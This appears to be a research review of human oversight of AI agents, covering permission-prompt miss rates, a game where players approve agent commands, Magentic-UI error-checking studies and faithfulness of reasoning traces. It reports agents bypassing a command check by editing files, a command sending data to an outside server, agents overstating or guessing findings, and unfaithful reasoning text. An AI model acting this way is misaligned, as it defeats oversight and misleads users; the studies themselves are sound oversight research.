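Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the check doesn't evaluate. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions the check did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

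This does not contradict the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues' test had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that people would do better. Since April, Anthropic has reduced the check's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7% in two weeks of work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. It did this mainly by giving the check more information about the user's environment, which wouldn't help with edits that bypass the check.

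Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice may still make sense even though people in the experiment caught so little, because someone who reviews two such changes a week and knows what each could break is in a very different position from a tester answering their fiftieth prompt.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

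People can do much better than 13.6%. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were threats. The average player caught about two in three threats, which Wauters reports as a mean accuracy of 66.3%.

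Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases everything on the computer, and 35.0% of commands that read files outside the task, such as cloud credentials. If Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands resembled the obviously destructive ones, people caught 88% of such commands in the game but 14% in the experiment.

Part of the players' success came from refusing many harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete old build files, a routine task for programmers. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Another 7% approved every command.

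The miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose toward the end of a run. Wauters suggests players may have been tiring or rushing to answer a few more prompts before time ran out. The game's results don't distinguish between the two explanations, and its time limit makes it a poor model of a long working day.

### Everyday users and standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond what the tasks required.

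One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For the second group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | People | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
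|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated check refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who reviewed every action also allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were not refusing everything. Treating the other 5.9% as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.8. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which lowered the group's blocking rate. Without that action, the group blocked 68% of the unnecessary ones. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because a user can be happy for an assistant to do something they didn't ask for.

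Standing rules did worst because people seldom used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant deciding later at a prompt. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 at a prompt. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked the two unrequested actions without blocking any necessary ones, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

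It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People with "never" rules didn't see the prompts those rules covered, so the remaining prompts went to people who may have been more willing to approve. That can't explain the whole difference, because the group blocked less even when Yan counted the actions its rules had stopped. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

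### How frequency and awareness change detection

The three studies differ in how often people saw a bad action and what they knew about the test.

| | Anthropic | Wauters | Yan, approving every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions among the prompts | One per session | About 34% | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| What people knew | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | That some commands were threats | That they had to supervise the assistant |
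| Bad actions refused | 13.6% | About 66% | 59.6% |
| Good actions refused | Not reported | No overall figure | About 6% |

As in the vigilance experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it does not depend on how long a person has been watching. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that adding reviewers may not solve the problem, because reviewers who all see few targets tend to make the same mistakes.

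Some of the effect is what one would expect from a sensible reviewer. Let p be the share of commands that are dangerous, and let L measure how suspicious a command looks, as the chance of seeing such a command if it is dangerous divided by the chance if it is safe. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse when

L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless refusal)/(cost of a miss)

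When p falls, the right-hand side rises, so the reviewer should require stronger evidence before refusing. The next table applies the rule to a reviewer who never tires and has a d′ of 2, assuming a miss is ten times as bad as a needless refusal.

| Dangerous commands | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 96% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.05% |

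The reviewer is equally good at recognising danger in every row. The result depends heavily on how harmful a miss is assumed to be, and ten to one is far too low if a miss could destroy a company's database. A miss had almost no consequences for Anthropic's testers, so under the formula their best choice was to approve nearly everything.

Knowing about the test affects both sides of this calculation. Players in the game expected threats and lost points for approving them. Yan's participants had just answered questions about whether an assistant should buy optional extras or read private messages without being asked, so they had reason to look for those actions. Anthropic's testers had no such warning, so their situation was more like ordinary work in that respect.

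But frequency can't explain everything. In Yan's second group, seven of the ten prompts concerned unrequested actions, nearly twice the share in the first group, yet people blocked slightly fewer of them. The studies also used different people and different commands, so the gap between 14% and 66% doesn't measure the effect of frequency alone.

### Answering a prompt and watching a stream

Anthropic's experiment is only indirect evidence about live monitoring, because a prompt stops the agent and requires an answer, while a stream continues whether or not the user responds. If people approve most dangerous commands when they have to make a decision, they would probably also miss many in a stream they can ignore. But answering dozens of prompts may create a habit of approving, and someone who glances at a stream only when a task begins won't have formed that habit.

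People who watch agents also look for problems other than risky commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% mentioned a risky command. A developer who misses a dangerous command may still notice that the agent is working on the wrong part of the program.

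Wauters's game provides the closest evidence on whether seeing an agent's steps helps users oversee it. One of its commands, `npm run analyze`, runs a script stored in the project's files. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time, more often than any other threat in the game. They were short of time, but they knew threats were coming and had the evidence on the screen.

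## Microsoft's studies of error finding in Magentic-UI traces

Players in Wauters's game had only seconds to read an agent's history. In three studies at Microsoft Research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people several minutes to check the work of Magentic-UI, the web agent from the aquarium example, and the participants still accepted many wrong answers. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents, so they were probably better at checking an agent's work than most customers would be.

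### What Magentic-UI puts on the screen

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a display with text on the left and the live browser and screenshots on the right. Each step of the plan is a collapsible banner. When the agent finishes a step, the software collapses the actions and leaves a summary. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Users can pause the agent, type a correction or take over the browser.

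Magentic-UI also prompts the user for permission before some actions. Its developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The software prompts the user before uploading a file, uses a second model to determine whether a particular click needs approval, and scrolls a page without prompting.

Run time is a useful warning sign that doesn't depend on the trace. On a set of 643 web tasks, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237, probably because the agent tried one approach after another in the runs that failed. An unusually long run is therefore worth checking, although some long runs succeed and some quick ones fail.

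### Three tasks at once

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the plans, watch the agent and step in. The table counts attempts by the person and the agent together, and some people tried a task more than once.

| Task | Right | Acceptable | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 8 | – | 1 | 5 |
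| Save all of a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 | 1 |

In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the browser on the other half of the screen showed that the cart held only two.

In most of the recipe runs that went wrong, the agent did not scroll through the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. A list of actions does not show a missing scroll, so a user could find this error only by looking at the page and wondering what was further down.

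The aquarium task went worst. The agent failed to find the youth price in six runs and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed the error, but they still had to find the real price, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

The invented prices used earlier show how much such a guess matters. Two adult tickets at $40 each and a youth ticket at an estimated $30 cost $110 per visit, or $440 for four visits. The passes cost $300, so the agent reports savings of $140. Each dollar of error in the youth price changes the savings by four dollars, so if the real price is $22, the family saves only $108. The passes would be worth buying even if the five-year-old got in free, so the error would not lead to a wrong decision. But parents can't work that out unless they know that the $30 is a guess.

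The agent's other assumptions also caused problems. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One wanted the agent to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but Magentic-UI failed to supply them.

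Strict marking doesn't explain the ten wrong answers. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

The way people checked explains more. Many looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only if the result seemed odd, and a savings figure based on a guessed price doesn't seem odd. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but chose not to check. One saw that the agent had taken prices from somewhere other than the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

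Participants still liked Magentic-UI. In the first report on the same sessions, Mozannar and colleagues found an average score of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 75% of participants agreed that the system was easy to use.

### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Since participants had found the trace long and repetitive, the researchers tried three ways of summarising it. They made each summary by hand from a finished run so that they could test the designs before building software to generate them. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a completed task. They judged whether the answer was correct, with the option of saying they had too little information to tell. They could still consult the full trace.

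| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy and what the agent assumed | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

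The most noticeable reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another believed the result because the agent's steps seemed logical.

This makes some sense, because a process can reveal real errors. One participant rejected a list of family hikes because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the people recommending them had children. But missing steps are much easier to see in a flowchart than steps the agent carried out badly, such as a price search that ended in a guess.

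Seeing that an agent followed a sensible process may raise a user's confidence in its answer only slightly. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, four because the plan was bad and 16 because the agent made a mistake while following a good plan. A user who spots every bad plan rejects four answers, and 80 of the remaining 96 are correct. Seeing a sensible process should therefore raise the user's confidence from 80% to about 83%. It would be stronger evidence if most errors came from bad plans, but in the first study many came from execution, such as when the agent guessed a price or did not scroll a page.

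Visible evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the summary included support for every criterion they could think of. Others did not open all the screenshots, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two designs made the result seem more certain than it was.

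The ranking of the three designs is weak evidence, because each design had its own three tasks. For example, flowchart users had to recognise that a link to dog genome files pointed to the wrong release, while specification users had to recognise that three of the five gyms listed near a museum in West Virginia did not belong, which they could check on a map. The best and worst designs differed by only six judgments. For five of the nine tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply, because they realised during the study that it was a valid interpretation.

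Before each review, participants estimated how long they would need to do the task themselves, and the averages for the three designs were between 7.1 and 7.7 minutes. Checking the agent's answer took about as long, at six to nine minutes. The comparison is rough because the measured times include talking aloud and typing a reply, and the estimates stopped at "10+". Still, an agent saves little effort if its user has to spend that long checking each answer.

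People's preferences also left it unclear which display to use. On average, they liked the specification best and the original trace least. But when asked which would best help them check an answer, eight of them ranked the original trace first overall because it had the most detail.

### The new interface against the original trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A separate list gave the agent's assumptions. Clicking an entry took the user to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence in the screenshots.

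Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Effect size (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
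| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

The effect size is Hedges' g, which expresses a difference relative to how much the results vary:

g = correction for small samples × (new average − original average) / standard deviation

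People caught errors 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation, about 62 seconds, gives an effect size of about −0.67, or −0.65 after correction. By convention, an effect of that size is between medium (0.5) and large (0.8).

The intervals are very wide. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for time to find errors includes zero, so the time saving might not be real. Only the interval for confidence in wrongly accepted answers excludes zero, and only barely. That result is also based on about 11 judgments per interface, and a few people may have made several of them.

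The published averages imply that people made 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the original trace and 37 with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the small difference in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they had only the original trace.

The change in confidence is more worrying than the average suggests. With the original trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). That doubt was useful because it could lead them to look again or avoid acting on the answer. With the new interface, their confidence was almost the same whether the answer they accepted was wrong (4.82) or right (4.71). If this result holds up in larger studies, the new interface removed that useful doubt without helping people find more errors.

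Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to missed errors. The researchers had added the ticks by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong to say it was met. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" about every tick. People also tended to check the parts where they could easily tell right from wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

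### Too much to read, or too little to find the error

A full trace overwhelms people because most of it does not matter. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and marked every step that a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, failed attempts and searches that found nothing useful.

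A perfect summary would therefore be about a quarter as long as the trace and lose nothing. But whoever writes it has to know which quarter to keep, which depends on where the error is. Magentic-UI's folded steps shorten the trace but have the same weakness as Claude Code's count of files, because they give the user no reason to open one step rather than another.

HANSEL, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to select the pages that support an answer. It reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still applied, highlights the relevant parts and lets the user work on the pages directly. If the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location and see the right results.

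Fourteen people tested it against a display with source links, using eight answers, half of them wrong. Both versions included the full trace. The task was harder than in the Microsoft study because participants had to submit the right answer, not just reject a wrong one.

| Measure | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
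| Average time for correct submissions | 168 s | 130 s |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

As in the third Microsoft study, people worked faster and felt more confident with HANSEL than with source links, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 out of 28 with source links. Across the two studies, people dealt correctly with 32 of 52 wrong answers using the new displays and 30 of 52 using the older ones. These totals are rough because the tasks and scoring differed, but they give little sign of a large improvement.

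HANSEL's selection rules could also hide the aquarium error. Under them, the model discards plans the agent abandoned, and when the researchers marked which steps mattered, they excluded failed attempts. The agent's failed search for a youth price might count as either. Zhang and colleagues reply that a gap in the evidence is informative because a user will notice that no page supports the claim. Users probably will notice when an answer has no supporting pages at all, but they are less likely to when the summary includes the right ticket page and only one of its prices is missing.

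The second Microsoft study used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, both now old models. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but this kind of error persists. In November 2026, *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues) tested six web agents on 220 tasks. The strongest, Google's Gemini agent, gave an answer that looked successful in 83.2% of its runs, but only 48.6% of its runs ended in an answer fully supported by what had appeared on its screen. In 12.7% of its runs, the agent never saw the evidence it needed, and in another 21.8% it claimed more than the evidence showed. An unsupported answer can still be right, as a guessed youth price can, but the user can't know without checking.

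### Requirements and assumptions linked to evidence

Despite the mixed results, listing requirements and assumptions is the most promising of these designs, because it can draw attention to something the agent did not do. For the aquarium task, a good list might look like this:

| Entry | Type | Mark | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an adult ticket | Requirement | Tick | Ticket page |
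| Price for a five-year-old | Requirement | Question mark | Ticket page, with no such price |
| Cost of annual passes for the family | Requirement | Tick | Membership page |
| The family lives outside Washington State | Assumption | – | Residency box left empty |
| Every visit costs the same | Assumption | – | Price for one day |

Parents could read this in a few seconds and know what to look up. They could also correct the assumption about where they live, which a list of actions would not have shown them. Several participants in the third study wanted to change the requirements and assumptions and have the agent update its answer.

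However, the list is useful only if its marks are accurate. In the Microsoft study, an agent would have earned a tick for claiming to have found the youth price. Judging each requirement from the recorded pages instead of the agent's description should make the marks more accurate. Nam and colleagues do this in their benchmark. People first list the evidence an answer needs, such as a price or an opening time. A model then extracts what was visible in the screenshots and checks it against their list. Its verdicts matched human judgments in 91% of 126 sampled runs. Agreement was only 58% to 72% when a model judged the screenshots directly, without extracting the evidence first.

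Two people wrote the requirements independently and agreed on 48 of 50 tasks, which suggests that it is usually clear what needs checking. But they were trained annotators with written guidelines. A product would need a model to write the list for each new request, and a requirement missing from the list can't get a question mark.

Models find unstated assumptions harder still, at least in software. In one test for *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, researchers deleted conditions from a program's written requirements and asked models to find the behaviour the requirements no longer covered. With a tool that organised the evidence, the best of eight models scored 0.56 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious findings. Without the tool, it scored 0.49. Checking how an agent worked is also less settled than checking its result. The automatic checkers in *The Art of Building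 Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) consistently agreed less with people on the process than on the outcome.

Even an accurate list can't show that a search was complete. In the third study, one wrong answer named a single member of Apple's board when three fitted the question, yet every fact about that person could have been correct. One participant said they could check whether certain facts were right but had to trust that the model had searched everywhere it should have.

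Developers could reduce the false confidence by removing the green ticks and showing only the question marks, crosses and assumptions, so that users see what remains to be checked. Nobody has tested this, and an empty list might be just as reassuring as a full row of ticks. However, two participants in the third study became suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions.

### What remains unknown about watching live

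The second and third studies used finished runs, so participants couldn't see the agent working or stop it. They also had nothing else to do. They caught 13 of the 24 errors, but they were already looking for them. If they checked only half of their agent's answers at home, and did so equally well, they would catch about 27% of the errors.

Live monitoring could be easier or harder than reviewing a finished run. Someone watching the agent give up on the youth price sees that event on its own, before a tidy final answer hides it. But the event may last only a few seconds, and the watcher doesn't yet know which steps will matter. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 developers, treats real-time monitoring and review after the run as separate forms of work, so success at one may not predict success at the other.

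The first study included live monitoring, but it had no comparison group and no reported viewing times. Seven participants stepped in because they thought the agent had made an error. Eight wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, and one said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose." Those who came back sometimes struggled to work out what had happened while they were away. Four wanted to return to a completed step, change it and let the agent continue from there, which Magentic-UI did not allow.

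Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose showing the requirements during the run and having an automatic judge update their status. The user could then see a question mark beside the youth price while there was still time to act. But users might also stop watching as the ticks accumulate. Researchers could test this by replaying recorded runs at their original speed, with and without the list, and letting people interrupt.

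## Reasoning traces and summaries as evidence that an answer is right

People who checked Magentic-UI's answers could look at its actions and screenshots. Many agents also provide an account of the model's reasoning, which a parent who doubts the $140 saving might open to see where the $30 youth price came from. Whether this helps depends partly on how much of the reasoning the user can see, and users of the best-known models never see the original text.

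### How a reasoning summary is made

A reasoning model generates a trace before it answers, and often adds to it between tool calls. With Claude, a different model summarizes the trace, and the summary can appear while Claude is still working. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace, and newer models return the summary only on request. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies a summary if the developer asks for one. Google offers summaries for its Gemini models in the same way. DeepSeek R1 is one of the few models that reveal the full trace, so researchers often use it in experiments.

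Suppose the aquarium agent's trace contains these lines: "The ticket page has no youth price. Children often pay about three-quarters of the adult price, so I'll use $30." A summary could read "Estimated the youth price because the page didn't list one" or "Worked out the cost of one family visit". Both are accurate, but only the first would show the parents that the youth price is an estimate.

Summaries leave out most of the text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that the summary for one mathematics problem kept only closing remarks about formatting the answer. Even a complete summary may give no reason to believe the answer. For example, OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France describes Paris as a well-known fact and then discusses the tone of the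 reply.

Anthropic's newer models can also write progress updates, which are notes for the person watching on what the model has just found and will do next. Developers can show these and keep the reasoning hidden. An update such as "No youth price on this page, using an estimate" would be ideal for the parents. But the model may skip any update, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, where a watcher probably needs them most. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI staff confirmed that the company's older o3 models sometimes omitted summaries too, particularly when they had tools available.

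### Faithful, readable and useful for finding errors

Researchers have tested three properties of displayed reasoning, and text can have any one of them without the others.

| Property | What it means | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The text reflects what produced the answer | They change the question or the text and see whether the answer changes |
| Readable | A person can follow what the model did | They ask people to describe the model's strategy or find a particular step |
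| Useful for finding errors | People reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones | They show people a mixture of right and wrong answers |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats faithfulness and validity as separate goals because a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning. If the agent guessed the youth price and the trace shows that it guessed, the trace is faithful but the reasoning is poor. Such a trace is still the best the parents could hope for after that error.

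An unfaithful trace can also be useful. If a model guesses the answer to a sum and then writes out correct arithmetic, a reader can use the arithmetic to check the answer, however the model reached it. This works for mathematics because the trace contains the proof, but a reader can't confirm an aquarium's ticket price from reasoning alone.

### Evidence on faithfulness

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful trace as one that carries the information from the question to the answer. When a trace is unfaithful, the model gets the answer directly from the question. The trace can still look plausible and agree with the answer, even though the model didn't use it to reach that answer.

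In a common test, researchers put a misleading hint in the question and, if the model follows it, check whether the model's text admits the hint's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test to open-weight models. Someone who read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the thinking text admitted the influence. In 11.8% of cases, neither the thinking text nor the answer admitted it. The thinking text was therefore much more revealing than the answer's explanation, which is a reason to show it to users. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites evidence that internal traces may be more faithful than visible answers, but notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

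The evidence is more encouraging for difficult tasks. Work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well, which may often be true of an agent that has to carry figures through several steps. But the paper also reviews evidence that models sometimes keep generating text long after their answer is fixed, so a paragraph that begins "Let me double-check" may have no chance of changing the result.

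Asking the agent about its reasoning afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that traces influence models' answers, but that models don't acknowledge this when asked. A parent who types "Did you guess any prices?" gets a newly generated reply, which may differ from the trace.

These studies examined models' own text, and a summary adds a second chance for information to disappear.

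### Following the reasoning

Full traces are long and repetitive, so *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turns them into interactive diagrams. A second model divides the trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarises each one. Users can open a phase to read the original text. One version shows the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

Eighteen people tried both diagrams and the raw text. They described the model's strategy better with the diagrams, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1.0 for the raw text. The median workload rating fell from 20.5 to 12.5 out of 100 with the block diagram. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the diagrams, and one participant compared the raw text to a book without chapters.

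None of this improved their judgment of whether the answer was correct. Seventeen people judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. But the questions were too easy to show a difference. In one, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the total of 72 is easy to work out without a trace. The study shows that diagrams make reasoning easier to follow, but it can't show whether this helps people find errors.

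The diagrams also showed that checking and refinement took up 88.3% of the steps in one of the three traces. Most participants linked their confidence to understanding the reasoning better, but some became more doubtful when they saw the model hesitate and check itself repeatedly. If some of that checking never affected the answer, it should not have made anyone more confident.

### Exam questions that people could not check

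Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used much harder questions in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to read an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

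The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays: the answer alone, the full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

The paper reports recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, the share of all their judgments that were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of two rates:

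accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / 2

The share of wrong answers rejected is therefore 2 × accuracy − recall. For the answer alone, that is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%. The last column of the table gives d′, the measure of sensitivity.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 47% | 47.3% | 0.19 |
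| Full trace | 76% | 45% | 41.9% | 0.58 |
| Summary | 65% | 48% | 43.6% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 43.9% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different rejection rates, including 46% for both the answer alone and the full trace.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". The rejection rates support "persuasive", since people accepted more answers when they saw the trace. They were no better at catching the wrong ones.

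The second part is harder to defend. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest when users saw only the answer. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by only about two. Users who saw it were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their d′, which measures this ability, was the highest of the five displays. The researchers attribute the answer-only group's high false trust to limited knowledge, but the other groups had similar backgrounds and lower false trust.

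The paper also says that showing arguments for and against an answer is the only display that genuinely improves people's ability to tell right from wrong. But by d′, this display and the full trace were about equally good, and accuracy was 60.4% with both. People who saw both sides were more willing to object, so they rejected more wrong answers and more right ones. That is useful when accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. But when errors are rare, most of the extra rejections are of right answers. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, replacing the trace with arguments for and against would lead them to reject about one more wrong answer and seven more right ones.

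All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 47% and 53% is about six judgments, and the main text includes no significance tests. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and no group's accuracy was far above 60%.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found only 56.5% of the full traces helpful, the lowest share for any type of explanation. The one-sided arguments scored highest, at 83.0%, although a different model had written them afterwards with no connection to how DeepSeek R1 worked.

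People appear to have judged answers partly by how well the trace read. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The published figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of the others, so a confusing trace was a weak warning sign. A summary could remove that sign by turning a muddled trace into a tidy paragraph, which may be one reason the summaries helped people less in telling right answers from wrong ones.

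The benefit also depended on whether people thought they could solve the problem themselves. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, accuracy rose from 47% with the answer alone to 57% with the summary and 59% with the full trace. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, the summary brought accuracy to only 52%, while arguments for and against brought it to 64%.

### The formats people prefer

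Another way to help readers is to change how the reasoning is laid out. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 generated solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and the researchers kept only the 27 problems that it solved correctly in every format. They planted one error in some of the solutions. Participants had to pick the faulty step or report that there was none.

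| Format | Preferred overall | Faulty step identified | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Decomposition into smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| One of several attempts, with their level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
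| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

Nearly half the participants preferred the plan or the decomposition, but on both measures of finding errors, participants did best with plain text. They did especially badly with the plan. A sound plan may have made people less suspicious of its execution, as the flowcharts seem to have done in Microsoft's study, though Lim and colleagues did not test this.

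The mismatch between preference and performance is smaller than it sounds. Thirteen participants preferred the plan and 11 preferred plain text, but plain text got the most votes (16) as the format that made errors easiest to detect. Participants judged decomposition, which breaks a problem into parts, less accurately. They chose it most often as the best format for critical evaluation, although it had the highest false-alarm rate. They still found 90.5% of the faulty steps with it, so the results are stronger evidence against plans and templates than against decomposition.

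The false-alarm rates are also based on very few cases. Each person judged each format once in this task, so 7.7% is at most two false alarms and 20.8% is five. The problems were not perfectly matched either, because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions only for decompositions and templates.

The solutions had fewer than four steps on average, so a participant could read every line. Plain text may lose its advantage in an agent's trace that runs to hundreds of lines. Even in these short solutions, participants barely agreed on which steps were most important, which suggests that users who skim a long trace may not stop at the right place.

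### Missing steps are harder to notice

Lim and colleagues planted only errors that were visible in the text, either wrong calculations or false premises. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, also tested omissions. They showed 800 people one case each, in which an AI model gave a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario and explained its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

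| Reasoning | People who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has no conflicting sentences to compare. The aquarium agent, for example, never stated its assumption about where the family lives.

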